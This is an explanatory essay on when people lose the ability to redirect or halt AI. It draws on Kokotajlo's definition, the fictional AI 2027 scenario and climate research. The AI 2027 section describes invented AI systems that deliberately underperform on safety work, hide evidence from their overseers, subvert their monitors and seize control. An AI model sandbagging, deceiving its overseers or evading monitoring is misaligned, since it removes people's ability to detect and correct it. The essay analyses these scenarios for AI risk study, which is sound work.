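# The point of no return for human course-correction over AI

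## What a point of no return is

An AI point of no return is the moment after which people can no longer redirect, slow or halt the development or deployment of artificial intelligence, or undo an existing deployment. The phrase comes from aviation. Pilots on a long flight over water calculate the last position from which they can return to the departure airport with a safe reserve of fuel. Nothing happens to the aircraft at that position. If the destination airport then closes, the pilots face the consequences hours later, long after they could have turned back.

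Writers on AI risk describe the same gap between the last chance to act and the harm itself. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) distinguishes the moment an AI technology becomes transformative from the moment an unstoppable system with harmful goals goes into use. A transformative technology changes the human habitat on a very large scale, but people might still be able to stop or reverse the change. Once the unstoppable system is in use, humanity can no longer prevent its own extinction, even if the extinction is some way off. A system can pass from the first state to the second while already in service, so the point of no return may come after its release.

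*Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence* (2019) likewise puts a possible point of no return well before superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human ability across all cognitive tasks. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) discusses the hopeful argument that humanity will pass a series of "checkpoints" at which it can still intervene. It casts doubt on whether any usable checkpoints would remain once a superintelligence exists, since such a system could make money on financial markets and exploit unknown flaws in government and military networks. If that is right, the last usable checkpoint comes before superintelligence, and people disagree considerably about which one it is.

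### What there is to correct

The options for correction depend on how developers make and run AI. An AI model is a computer program, and most current models have learned from data instead of following hand-written rules. A trained model is made up of numbers called weights, and anyone with a copy of them and enough hardware can run it. Training sets the weights by repeatedly adjusting them over a vast stock of examples. The first stage of training takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science by more than 100 experts. Running the finished model, called inference, needs far less hardware. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes the model as the engine of an AI system, which adds parts such as a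 user interface and content filters. Deployment puts that system into use. Misalignment is an AI's tendency to use its abilities in ways that conflict with what its developers, its users or society intend.

Course correction can take several forms. Halting development means that nobody trains more capable models, while existing ones keep running. Halting deployment means that developers hold a system back or take it out of service, though research may continue privately. People can also redirect development or deployment without stopping it. For example, a laboratory could move its chips from making models more capable to making them safer, or a ministry could allow AI in tax offices but bar it from the power grid. Undoing a deployment is usually hardest, because somebody has to rebuild what AI replaced, including the trained staff, or retrieve copies that the developer no longer controls.

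A government could keep one of these options long after losing another. For example, once a company has published a model's weights, a government can't count on getting every copy back, but it may still be able to stop the company from training a successor.

### The four parts of a claim

In February 2025 Elon Musk declared, "We are on the event horizon of the singularity." Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote that June that "we are past the event horizon". *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) quotes both men and explains the metaphor: the event horizon is the boundary of a black hole, and here it stands for the arrival of a system that can improve itself without human help. Nobody could check either statement as it stands, because neither identifies who has lost the ability to do what. A claim that people can check specifies four things:

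1. Who acts. This may be one company, one government, an alliance or humanity as a whole. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster of AI progress, puts the people working to reduce AI risk in this place.
2. What they want to achieve, such as a worldwide halt to training or the removal of AI from one country's hospitals.
3. Which interventions they have, from a company's own off switch to a treaty with inspectors.
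4. What risk of failure they accept.

For the pilots, the answers are the crew, a landing at the departure airport, turning back with the fuel on board, and a fuel reserve for headwinds. Changing any of these moves the point. For example, a crew willing to land with empty tanks can fly farther before turning back.

The accepted risk is the part of the definition that people most often leave out, but without it, no date in a gradual decline can be identified as the point of no return. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a government's chance of achieving a worldwide halt is 95% today and falls by five percentage points a year. If the government insists on a 90% chance of success, its point of no return is one year away. If it will accept a 50% chance, the point is nine years away, even though the decline is the same. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026), a paper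 on what it means to be in control, leaves the standard of reliability to whoever sets the goal, and gives the example of engineers who require a machine to work within its limits 95% of the time.

Interventions also take time to work. Chin and colleagues describe a doctor who rightly prescribes antibiotics for a patient whose infection spreads before the medicine arrives. An intervention's lead time is the time between deciding on it and when it takes effect. If a treaty takes three years to negotiate and enforce, and it has to be working by 2035, governments must start by 2032, whatever conditions are like that year.

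Preparation can delay the point of no return. In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) sorts emergencies into those where regaining control is "impossible" and those where it is "extremely costly". He argues that engineers can move some emergencies from the first group to the second by preparing in advance, for example by giving people physical controls for shutting down energy infrastructure quickly.

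### Technical, economic and political versions

People can lose the ability to correct course for quite different reasons, and the remedies differ accordingly.

| Version | Why correction fails | Plain example |
|---|---|---|
| Technical | Nobody has working means to stop the systems or the research, whatever people want. | An AI system has copied itself to computers that nobody can find. |
| Economic | The means exist, but withdrawing AI would cost more than society will bear. | AI runs a country's hospitals and payments, and the staff who once did the work have gone. |
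| Political | The means exist and the cost is bearable, but those who want correction lack the power or agreement to impose it. | Two rival governments could each stop their own laboratories, and neither will stop first. |

Chin and colleagues use a heating system to illustrate the difference between what a system can do and what it will do. One heater may be too weak to keep a room warm in a blizzard. Another may be strong enough, but its owner has capped its power to save fuel, so it can warm the room but won't. They also mention a parliament that is too deadlocked to set a goal in one area while it governs normally in others. The room is equally cold whether the heater is too weak, the owner won't pay for the fuel, or the household can't agree to turn the heat up, but a new heater helps only in the first case.

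Much of the literature on AI risk blurs these distinctions. Bengio and colleagues define loss of control as a situation in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is "either extremely costly or impossible", which covers a very wide range. Gruetzemacher builds on that definition and groups people who have become too dependent on AI with people who cannot collectively decide to shut it off, though the first is mainly an economic problem and the second a political one. *The Closing Window* (2026), an analysis of how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, is stricter. It separates trends that would effectively remove that ability from trends that would only make restraint more expensive.

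The economic version is the hardest to define, because how much economic loss a society will accept depends on what it fears. A country that would never switch off its payment system over a suspected fault might do so during an attack. A society that has passed an economic point of no return may therefore still turn back if it is alarmed enough, at least where the old way of working survives. Where it does not, the change may show hysteresis, meaning that it is harder to reverse than it was to make.

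### Events that people confuse with it

Bengio and colleagues define artificial general intelligence, the usual name for human-level AI, as a hypothetical AI that equals or surpasses people on all or almost all cognitive tasks. This definition describes the AI's ability and doesn't specify whether anyone can still stop it. A society could become unable to stop using much weaker systems, and a laboratory could build a human-level system and keep it switched off.

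An AI takeover, in which AI systems seize power from people, would probably end most chances of correction, but the last chance to prevent one would come earlier. People can also lose the ability to correct course without a takeover. Bengio and colleagues distinguish active loss of control, where AI systems undermine human control, from passive loss of control, where people rely on AI so heavily for important decisions that human control decays. A point of no return does not imply extinction either. Gruetzemacher notes that irrecoverable outcomes would vary in severity, and that some would leave humanity alive but marginalised. Experts disagree about how likely any of this is. Bengio and colleagues report that some find extinction plausible, while others expect that AI will never acquire the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour.

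Loss of control over one AI system is the idea most easily confused with a point of no return. A company that loses control of a program for an afternoon and then shuts down the servers has not passed a point of no return. Chin and colleagues question whether people need direct control over AI at all. They define control as the ability to set and reliably achieve plausibly attainable goals that would not come about by themselves. Control in this sense depends on whether people still get the things they care about, such as a steady supply of food. A delivery company, for example, gets parcels delivered by setting routes and paying bonuses, without steering its drivers' trucks.

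According to the paper, people need four things to be in control: the ability to set goals and re-set them when circumstances change; a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening; enough capacity to counter whatever disturbs their plans; and an organisation whose parts work in compatible directions. Control is also relative to who has it and at what level, so losing it at a lower level does not necessarily mean losing it at a higher one. For example, a traveller who cannot follow the planned route because a road is blocked can book a later flight and still have most of the holiday.

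People might keep control of what they care about without directly controlling AI systems. A government that cannot recall a dangerous model from everyone who has downloaded it might still protect the hospitals that the model could help criminals attack, by repairing their software faster than attackers find the flaws. It would have passed the point of no return for recalling the model, but not for keeping hospitals open. The reverse can also happen. The paper mentions courts swamped with AI-generated fake evidence. Such a court can lose control of its own work even if every system involved can be switched off and no AI has gained control of anything.

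It is less clear how reassuring this is. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* offers a framework with illustrations but does not measure how often people keep their higher goals after losing the lower ones. Re-setting goals also looks like a much weaker option against the sort of superintelligence that can break into military networks. And if re-setting goals counts as control, a society could keep lowering its goals until it wanted only what AI left to it. Chin and colleagues anticipate this problem and treat a drift towards worse goals as a failure of control, judged against the higher goals that the lower ones were meant to serve, but somebody still has to say what those higher goals are.

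### Sharp, gradual and visible only afterwards

People can lose the ability to correct course in a single event or gradually over years. In either case, they may notice the loss as it happens, or only when they try to correct course and fail, or even later.

A sharp loss can be public, as when a company announces that it has published a model's weights. It can also go unnoticed. Thieves might copy the weights in one night, and the developer might not find out until months later. Or training might give a model a dangerous ability that the tests miss. This worry is growing because models now regularly recognise test prompts as tests, as Bengio and colleagues report.

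Gradual change is sometimes easy to follow. According to figures cited by Bengio and colleagues, about 30% of American workers used general-purpose AI in December 2024 and 46% did by the middle of 2025, and later surveys can track further change. The decay of human skill is harder to see while the AI is still available. Chin and colleagues describe three randomised trials in which participants worked with an AI assistant until the experimenters withdrew it without warning. These participants then solved 57% of fraction problems, compared with 73% for people who had never had the assistant. This short experiment on school exercises is weak evidence about what happens to a profession over a decade, but it does show how such a loss could be detected, which requires taking the AI away and testing people without it.

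People may see a trend clearly and still not know where its point of no return is. Surveys of AI use, for example, do not show the percentage at which withdrawal would become unbearable. *The Closing Window* describes ways governments could lose control of AI and similarly acknowledges that nobody currently knows how far AI hardware can spread before it has spread too far, or knows what a model will be able to do until its developers have trained it.

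## Kokotajlo's definition and the vote in AI 2027

In *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over*, Kokotajlo (2020) defined the point of no return as the day "we AI risk reducers" lose the ability to significantly reduce AI risk. He published the post in October on LessWrong, an internet forum about reasoning and AI risk. Forecasters usually tried to date more dramatic events, such as the deployment of superhuman AGI or the first time the world economy doubles in four years. Kokotajlo argued that the point of no return might come years before either event.

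Kokotajlo kept having to explain the idea to people, and he mainly used it for career planning. Somebody who wants to reduce AI risk and expects an AI takeover soon should avoid careers that take a long time to become useful. Kokotajlo added that a career can become useful before the takeover and still be too late. For example, a hypothetical student who starts a six-year doctorate in 2020 and expects a takeover in 2035 seems to have nine years for useful work after graduating. If the point of no return falls in 2027, she has only one. In a later edit to the post, Kokotajlo separated points of no return caused by AI from those with other causes, such as nuclear war or a pandemic. Forecasts of AI progress cover only the first kind, but the student should allow for both, since a nuclear war would also ruin her plans.

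Kokotajlo quotes the philosopher Toby Ord making basically the same point about existential risks, the risks of human extinction or of a collapse from which civilisation never recovers. Ord mentioned climate change, whose effects come so late that people may pass the point of no return before they feel them. He advised paying attention to "the time when you can do something about it" instead of the time of the event. Climate researchers can calculate such dates from climate models, but nobody has a comparable model of how much influence a few hundred worried people have over AI.

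The post gives three examples of a world in which it is already too late, although no AI is giving anybody orders.

In the first, a developer has built a superhuman AGI and keeps it isolated. Nobody knows how to align it, and other developers will soon build their own, before anyone can convince them of the danger. They will deploy a misaligned system, and only another misaligned system could oppose it. The conquest of the world might still take years, but the people trying to reduce the risk have already run out of lead time.

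In the second, many weak and narrow AIs spread through the economy. Their abilities improve much faster than safety techniques do, and they make so much money that political opposition blocks any attempt to slow them down or keep them out of positions of power. The risk reducers wish they had done more safety research earlier, or had built a political movement while the opposition was weaker. A government could still outlaw the dangerous uses, but the people who want such a law are too weak politically to get it passed.

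The third example involves the least capable AI. The systems are good at persuasion and little else, but powerful factions have used them to make politics so tribal that no government or AI project will take the risk seriously. Kokotajlo adds a variant in which the risk reducers' community has fallen apart or become worse at finding out what is true. The group then passes its point of no return without any change in AI technology or the government's powers.

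The "we" in the definition therefore means the people trying to reduce AI risk, not humanity as a whole. In the third example, a president could order a halt to AI development the next morning, but the risk reducers have passed their point of no return because they can't get him to do it. If he changed his mind for his own reasons, humanity would be saved by luck after the risk reducers had lost their influence. Reading "it is too late" as a statement about humanity leads to a much gloomier conclusion than the definition supports.

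The post also contains two versions of the definition, which can give different dates. In the opening version, the point comes when the group can no longer reduce the risk significantly. In the concluding version, it comes when the group has significantly less influence over the future than it used to. Suppose a group could lower the risk of catastrophe by 40 percentage points this year but only 20 next year. By next year its influence would have halved, so it would have passed the point in the concluding version, but not in the opening version, because 20 percentage points is still a significant reduction.

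### The falling ball

A commenter on *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over* agreed that people have to prevent an event before it happens, but objected that Kokotajlo treated the point of no return as a feature of the world. The commenter argued that it is a feature of somebody's plans and exists only relative to a class of interventions.

The critic's example is a ball with a mass of 1 kg that falls towards the ground, and somebody who wants to stop it with a net. Gravity adds 9.8 metres per second to the ball's speed every second. Its momentum, which is mass times velocity, therefore grows by 9.8 kg·m/s every second. (The comment states the strength of the net as a force, but the calculation works for momentum.) If the net can hold a momentum of *p*, and air resistance is negligible, the last moment at which it can stop the ball is

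*t* = *p* / 9.8 seconds after the start of the fall.

A net that holds 49 kg·m/s can no longer stop the ball after it has fallen for 5 seconds, and one that holds 98 kg·m/s can no longer stop it after 10. If the ball starts from a height of 1,000 metres, it lands after about 14.3 seconds with either net. The time of impact depends only on the ball and the height, but the point of no return also depends on the net, so it is undefined unless a net is specified. From a height of 100 metres, the ball lands after about 4.5 seconds, when both nets would still hold, so neither has a point of no return before the impact.

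Lead time also changes the answer. If the net takes three seconds to spread, the person with the weaker net must decide within two seconds, and the person with the stronger net within seven.

As the critic pointed out, nobody can use the ball's point of no return to decide how strong a net to buy, because that point depends on the net. For the same reason, a forecaster can't give the student with the doctorate a single date for comparing her two possible careers. If she plans to invent a method for aligning superhuman AI, her deadline depends on how long the method takes to test and how quickly companies would adopt it. If she plans to draft legislation, it depends on how long a parliament takes to pass a bill.

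Kokotajlo agreed but said he had not made the mistake himself. His post had tied the point of no return to a "we", a group or even a single person with some current influence that might shrink drastically. Another participant defended him on similar grounds, noting that the post's first sentence already describes an ability to do something. This answers half of the objection, because it identifies who has the influence but leaves open how much they have.

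The critic's broader objection was that influence over AI in the real world depends on so many things that there is probably no identifiable point at which it runs out. If everything did go wrong at a single event, that would be surprising and would need explaining. The critic argued that a pessimist about alignment should think most of the influence disappeared long ago. Some was lost when OpenAI launched, some in 1960, when Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, did not drop everything to work on alignment, and some when the ancient Greeks failed to discover natural selection. Kokotajlo had allowed in his post that the loss might be gradual and might have begun years before. The critic complained that he mentioned this as an afterthought, when any single date could only roughly approximate a gradual loss.

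Kokotajlo answered that he measures the loss against the influence the group has now, regardless of whether it had far more five years ago. The point of no return comes when most of the remaining influence, however small, is gone.

This resolves the case of the ancient Greeks, but it gives an odd result if influence declines smoothly. If a group's influence halves every two years and "mostly" means 90%, losing 90% takes 2 × log₂ 10, or about 6.6 years. At the start of 2020, the group would put its point of no return in the second half of 2026. At the start of 2026, it would put it in the second half of 2032. The point is always 6.6 years ahead, so the group never reaches it, even though by 2040 it has about a thousandth of the influence it had in 2020.

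A fixed starting year solves this problem. The group lost 90% of its 2020 influence in 2026, and that remains true whenever anyone asks, though someone still has to choose the 90% threshold.

The starting year and threshold matter little if the loss is sudden. Suppose the group's influence stays level until a particular decision and then drops by 95%. Any starting year before the decision gives the same date, and so does any threshold up to 95%. The definition's usefulness therefore depends on whether influence over AI is lost gradually or suddenly, and neither side in the exchange offered evidence about that. Both sides also wrote as if influence could only fall, but it can rise, for example when an accident alarms the public.

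Another participant in the comments defended the rough date as a planning tool and compared it with the film *Armageddon*, in which a crew has to blow up an asteroid early enough for the pieces to miss the Earth. Without at least a crude idea of when their influence will shrink, planners will plan as if they have until the impact. The same participant argued that what people "could" do should include only things they know how to do. In principle anybody could happen to type the code of a friendly superintelligence, so if every possible action counted, there would never be a point of no return.

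By the end, the critic no longer saw a substantive disagreement, and Kokotajlo offered to call the date a clarifying toy model if he revised the post. The term continued to bother people on the forum, where a post titled *Replacement for PONR concept* ("point of no return") appeared in September 2022.

### The committee's vote

Kokotajlo later helped write *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025), a scenario in which a single decision seems to settle the outcome. It was published in April 2025 and follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, month by month until the company builds superintelligence. In 2026 Kokotajlo described it to Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, as a concrete possible future in about 50 pages.

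AI 2027 is useful here as an illustration, not as evidence. It drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people, but its events are made up. In November 2025 the authors added a note explaining that 2027 had been their single most likely year for AGI and that their median estimates were somewhat later. Because they chose the facts, the story can show which date the definition picks out when somebody knows all of them. It can't show that real influence would collapse at one vote, and Kokotajlo contributed to both the definition and the story.

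In September 2027 of the *AI 2027* scenario, OpenBrain is running 300,000 copies of a model called Agent-4 at about 50 times human thinking speed. Together they make a year's worth of progress in algorithms every week. The company trained Agent-4 mostly to succeed at difficult tasks and only a little to be honest. Outside a narrow range of checkable subjects, the training process could not distinguish honest answers from answers that only looked honest. As a result, Agent-4 wants to continue its research and gain influence, and it does not really care what people want. It plans to build a successor that is loyal to itself, and deliberately does poor work on any safety research that might expose it.

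An older model, Agent-3, helps the company notice this. It finds that copies of Agent-4 do better at some safety tasks when random noise is added to them, as if they had been trying to do badly. Tools that measure activity inside the model also suggest that Agent-4 is thinking about deception and AI takeover when its work gives it no reason to. Each sign could have an innocent explanation. The safety team wants to suspend Agent-4 and go back to Agent-3, which would design a more transparent successor.

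A whistleblower leaks the team's memo to the *New York Times* in October. The public is furious, foreign leaders demand a pause, and the White House sets up an Oversight Committee of company leaders and government representatives. The worried researchers tell the committee that years of progress are happening in weeks, that the whole project depends on Agent-4, and that continuing to trust it carries a serious risk of a takeover. Other researchers and executives reply that the evidence is inconclusive and that DeepCent, the leading Chinese company, is only two months behind. A slowdown would give up the American lead unless the government sabotaged the Chinese project, probably by military attack, or negotiated a treaty at the last minute. The chief executive proposes a compromise in which Agent-4 receives more safety training and better monitoring while work continues at almost full speed.

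AI 2027 has two endings. In the race ending, the committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4. The company's quick fixes remove the warning signs but not the underlying problem. In November Agent-4 finishes its successor, Agent-5, which is loyal to Agent-4. Agent-5 then shows the committee evidence that builds trust and withholds evidence that would make them stop. China offers large concessions for a treaty to pause AI development. Most of the American public favours talks, but the president refuses because the United States is winning. By mid-2028 Agent-5 has completely subverted the systems that monitor it, and the armed forces are accelerating its deployment. In mid-2030 Agent-5's successor releases biological weapons that kill almost everyone.

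In the slowdown ending, the committee instead votes 6–4 to slow down. The company cuts the copies of Agent-4 off from their shared memory, so they have to message each other in English, and brings in several dozen outside specialists. The specialists put the same questions to isolated copies of the model, which can't agree on a story and so contradict each other. This persuades the company to shut Agent-4 down. It goes back to older models and builds a weaker but more transparent one called Safer-1, which speeds up AI research 20-fold, compared with 70-fold for Agent-4. People stay in control, although a very small group of them ends up with most of the power. *AI 2027* does not recommend this course. It prefers the vote to slow down but rejects many of the other choices in that ending.

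In the race ending, about two years and eight months pass between the vote and the killings. This is the gap that Kokotajlo described in 2020. Life improves during most of it, as the economy booms and new medicines arrive every week, and people who predicted disaster are mocked.

The vote is not the last chance for everyone, however. In December 2027 people could probably still pull the plug on Agent-5 if they tried, according to *AI 2027*, and that is "probably the last month" in which they have any plausible chance of controlling their future. Several opportunities to change course therefore lie on either side of the vote:

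| Time in the race ending | What happens | What people could have done instead |
|---|---|---|
| 2027, before the vote | OpenBrain has about ten experienced alignment researchers on its secret project. | Hire more of them and check the models more thoroughly |
| October 2027 | The committee votes to keep using Agent-4. | Return to Agent-3 and investigate |
| November 2027 | The president turns down China's offer. | Negotiate a joint pause |
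| December 2027 | Agent-5 becomes an adviser to senior officials. | Shut it down by force |
| Mid-2028 | Agent-5 has subverted its monitors. | Probably nothing |

Which of these is the point of no return depends on whose influence is being considered. The safety researchers lose theirs at the vote. A footnote in *AI 2027* mentions that they keep looking for ways to catch the model, but the model is getting smarter every week. The committee keeps its power for two more months, since it could vote again. American voters never get a chance to intervene, because their next presidential election is in November 2028, eleven months after the last month in which it could have helped.

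The kind of loss also changes along the way. In October it is political, because OpenBrain can switch Agent-4 off but the members who want to do so are two votes short of a majority. By mid-2028 it is technical, because nobody has a reliable way to stop Agent-5. In December 2027 it is somewhere in between. The off switch probably works, but the people who control it have no evidence that they should use it, and they depend on Agent-5 so much that losing it would feel disabling. Some writers call it a hard point of no return when people cannot switch a system off, and a soft one when they can but lack the will.

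### Pushing the date back

One natural candidate for the point of no return in the race ending is the vote that clears Agent-4, because from then on even the people in charge can't find out that the system is misaligned. The committee has something to vote on only because the company caught Agent-4, and *AI 2027* calls it "very plausible" that a company would not catch such a model. In that case there would be no memo, leak or committee, and the last decision that could have made a difference would be the company's earlier decision about how much to spend on checking whether its models were aligned.

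Another footnote in AI 2027 gives some idea of how small that spending is. It considers a company that uses 1% of its computing power for monitoring. If the monitor needs a tenth as much computing power as Agent-4, the company can check a tenth of Agent-4's computation. Checking all of it would take 10% of the company's computing power. The company is also short of people. In the slowdown ending, it brings in outside researchers and multiplies its expertise by five within weeks, and nothing in the story explains why it could not have done so in the spring.

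More spending might not have been enough. Agent-4 is much smarter than the models that monitor it, so they might not have detected a plot even with a complete record of its work. The case for the earlier date is that checks are most useful before a model becomes smart enough to evade them.

If the point of no return moves from the vote back to the budget, it is hard to see why it should stop there, since the budget had causes too. OpenBrain spent little on checks because it was racing DeepCent. The race had intensified in February 2027, when Chinese spies stole the weights of an earlier model. The spies succeeded because OpenBrain, which was growing fast and wanted to grow faster, had improved its security too slowly. The same reasoning would move the date back to Wiener in 1960 and then to the Greeks.

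There is a last chance to prevent the disaster, but no first decision that contributed to it, because every decision had causes of its own. The small budget made the committee's task harder, but six members could still have voted to stop in October, as six do in the other ending. An earlier mistake counts as the point of no return only if it leaves people with no later opportunity that is good enough for them.

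People who accept different levels of risk can place the point of no return at different dates, though each of them has only one date. Suppose that thorough checks in the spring of 2027 would have given people a 70% chance of staying in control, a vote to stop in October a 40% chance, and a forced shutdown in December a 10% chance. (The scenario gives no such figures.) People who insist on better than even odds passed their point of no return in the spring. Those who would settle for one chance in three passed it at the October vote, and those who would settle for one in twenty passed it at the end of December.

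This is a good answer to the regress, but it doesn't help the committee much. Its members do not know the percentages. The six who vote to continue believe they are taking a manageable risk, and nothing bad happens in the following months to correct them. Readers know that December 2027 was probably the last chance because AI 2027 says so, but a real committee would not be told. Even if influence does collapse at a single decision, the people who make it may be unable to distinguish it from their other decisions that year.

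The vote also may not offer a real choice. To cut Agent-4's copies off from their shared memory, OpenBrain would have to plan, program and test the change without Agent-4 noticing, and Agent-4 runs the company's cybersecurity. In the story's defence, Agent-4 may be far better at AI research than at office politics, and the committee could give the order before Agent-4 had time to react. AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a later scenario from the same group, names the successful shutdown of Agent-4 as a key point on which it departs from the earlier story. If Agent-4 could have resisted, the committee was already too late in October whichever way it voted, and its last chance would have been before the company put Agent-4 in charge of security.

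A successful shutdown would not have ended the danger either. In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain's models have designed a superintelligent successor, Safer-4, by April 2028. The company's safety researchers believe that they have only one chance to get its goals right, and that if they fail they will find out too late. Some of them beg for more time, but the company goes on because the Chinese project is close behind. Safer-4 turns out to be aligned because the authors chose to write a hopeful ending. The committee's good decision in October gained six months, after which another group faces a similar decision and is less able to understand what it is deciding.

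Kokotajlo and his colleagues have since proposed a way for people to keep their last chance to change course. Their 2026 scenario *AI 2040: Plan A*, as summarised by Rodriguez and Cox for the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a verified agreement between the United States and China to ban runaway self-improvement in AI. Superintelligence then arrives in 2040, after a cautious decade in which people solve alignment, spread the power that AI brings more widely, and keep the process reversible. Larsen, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, told Axios' *First look* (2026) that development should take "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year." The plan is also a forecast about what two rival governments could agree on, and it may prove wrong. But it does not require anybody to find the exact point of no return, and a decade is long enough for interventions that came too late in the race ending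 of *AI 2027*, including a presidential election.

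## How climate research calculates a point of no return

The falling ball has an exact point of no return because the critic who invented the example specified everything that matters, including the strength of the net. Climate researchers have specified a real problem in the same way. In *The point of no return for climate action*, Aengenheyster, Feng and colleagues (2018) calculated the last year in which the world could start cutting carbon dioxide emissions and still have a 67% chance of keeping global warming below 2 °C in 2100. That year is 2035 if the share of renewable energy then rises by two percentage points a year.

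This result specifies a goal, an intervention, its speed and an accepted risk. The calculation treats the whole world as a single decision-maker. Economists have used laboratory games to study the separate question of whether governments would agree to start.

### From emissions to a date

The researchers needed to run a climate model thousands of times, which is impossible with the detailed simulations that climate scientists normally use, so they built a small model that imitates those simulations. Their data came from CMIP5, a project in which research groups ran many global climate models on the same scenarios. In one scenario, the carbon dioxide in the air suddenly quadruples, and the simulated warming over the next 140 years shows how quickly the temperature responds.

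The small model works in three steps:

1. Emissions raise the concentration of carbon dioxide in the air. In the model, about 22% of any emission stays there permanently. The oceans and the land absorb the rest, some of it within a few years and some over centuries.
2. The concentration determines the extra heating. Each doubling of the concentration adds the same amount of heat. The researchers multiply the result by 1.48 to allow for other greenhouse gases and for carbon dioxide that does not come from fossil fuels.
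3. The temperature follows the heating with a delay. Part of the response takes about a year, part takes about eight years, and the rest takes centuries.

Climate models disagree about how much warming a given amount of emissions causes. The researchers represent this disagreement with random noise, so each run of the small model is one possible future climate. They adjusted the noise until repeated runs spread out about as widely as the large models' results.

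The calculation also needs an intervention, in this case a plan to cut emissions. Emissions grow by 1% a year until the plan starts. The share of energy from non-fossil sources, which was 14% in 2015, then rises steadily to 100%. This takes 43 years in the moderate plan, at two percentage points a year, and about 17 years in the fast plan, at five. The capture of carbon dioxide from the remaining fossil fuels expands at the same pace. In an extreme plan, emissions fall to zero overnight. No government could do this, but it is included to find the latest physically possible start date.

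The researchers then choose a start year and work out how often warming in 2100 stays below the target. With the moderate plan and a 2 °C target, the chance is 67% if the cuts start in 2035 and 47% if they start in 2040. The point of no return is the year when this chance drops below the level the policymaker requires.

The carbon budget, a more familiar quantity in climate policy, is the total amount of carbon the world can still emit without missing its target. Aengenheyster and colleagues calculated this too, by running 6,000 emission plans 8,000 times each. For a 67% chance of staying below 1.5 °C, the budget was 198 billion tonnes of carbon from 2015 onwards. The budget alone doesn't determine when emission cuts must start, because emissions continue while the energy system changes. The world would emit 109 billion tonnes if it carried on as before until 2025 and then stopped overnight,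 but 183 billion, nearly the whole budget, if it started the fast plan in 2025 instead. The point of no return for the fast plan is therefore only two years later, in 2027.

### What moves the date

The dates below assume that nobody removes carbon dioxide from the air later in the century.

| Target for 2100 | Plan | 50% chance | 67% chance | 90% chance | 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 °C | Moderate | 2040 | 2035 | 2026 | 2022 |
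| 2 °C | Fast | 2050 | 2045 | 2036 | 2032 |
| 2 °C | Overnight | 2056 | 2051 | 2042 | 2038 |
| 1.5 °C | Moderate | 2022 | 2018 | Too late | Too late |
| 1.5 °C | Fast | 2032 | 2027 | 2020 | 2016 |
| 1.5 °C | Overnight | 2038 | 2034 | 2026 | 2022 |

Tightening the target from 2 °C to 1.5 °C makes the point of no return 16 to 18 years earlier. Replacing the moderate plan with the fast one delays it by about ten years. Large-scale removal of carbon dioxide towards the end of the century would delay it by six to ten years. For example, with the moderate plan and a 67% chance of meeting the target, removal moves the date from 2035 to 2042 for 2 °C, and from 2018 to 2026 for 1.5 °C.

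The deadline depends as much on the accepted risk as on the target. The moderate plan could start as late as 2040 and still give even odds of staying below 2 °C, but it had to start by 2022 to give a 95% chance. When the researchers remove the noise from their model, the deadline is 2038, so uncertainty about the climate moves it 16 years earlier for the most cautious policymakers.

The speed of the cuts is the least realistic input. The share of non-fossil energy rose from 13.55% in 2005 to 14% in 2015, so even the "moderate" plan requires it to grow more than 40 times as fast. One expert in Science Media Center's *Klimawandel*, a collection of reactions to the paper, pointed out that many measures take a long time to plan, and that some steps taken today could make later targets harder to reach.

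Aengenheyster and colleagues describe their dates as accurate to within a few years, but their own checks show that a 10% change in the factor that accounts for other greenhouse gases can move the date by up to eight years. They also say that the dates may be a little too optimistic, partly because the calculation looks only at the temperature in 2100 and permits a hotter period before then. Imperial College London's *Shifting the focus of climate-change strategies may benefit younger generations* criticises this kind of target because the Paris Agreement of 2015 set a limit for all years, not just 2100.

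### The general form and its missing inputs for AI

The same calculation can be written for any goal *G*, intervention *I*, speed *v* and required probability *p*:

*t*\* = the latest *t* for which P(*G* | *I* starts at time *t* and proceeds at speed *v*) ≥ *p*

The vertical bar means "given that". If an intervention can only start *L* years after the decision, the decision has to come by *t*\* − *L*. Sometimes no *t* satisfies the condition, as with the moderate plan and a 90% chance of staying below 1.5 °C. The group is then already too late, at least with that intervention.

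The formula also assumes that delay only ever reduces the chance of success. This is true in the climate model, where every year of waiting adds carbon to the air. With AI, the chance of a worldwide halt might fall below *p* for a few years and then recover after an accident, so people could identify only in retrospect the last date on which it was high enough.

Most of the other inputs have no agreed counterpart for AI either. Suppose somebody claims that after 2030 it will be too late for a treaty between the United States and China to prevent a loss of control over AI. This claim has the right form but lacks several numbers.

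The first problem in applying this method to AI is defining the limit to stay within. Scientists can measure temperature, and governments have agreed on limits for it. Nobody has a comparable measure of human control over AI, and experts disagree on what losing it would mean. Climate researchers also have a simple physical relationship to work with, in which peak warming depends on the total carbon emitted and hardly at all on when people emit it. The closest equivalent for AI might be training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model. However, better algorithms can produce a more capable model with the same compute, and there is no accepted formula for converting compute into danger.

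AI research also has no equivalent of CMIP5, a set of climate models that rest on known physics and that researchers can compare with each other and with past temperatures. A scenario such as *AI 2027* describes one possible course of events in detail, but it can't provide a probability distribution. The speed of the intervention is equally uncertain. Statistics show how fast renewable energy has grown, but nobody has ever enforced a worldwide halt to AI training, so there is no record of how long one takes. A laboratory that expects a ban may also hurry to finish its model first, whereas the atmosphere does not react to plans for cutting emissions.

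The required probability of success is a judgement in both fields. Aengenheyster and colleagues use 67% by default and call for more debate about the choice. That leaves a one-in-three chance of failure, which may be tolerable when failure means 2.1 °C of warming instead of 1.9 °C, but would seem too high when failure could include human extinction.

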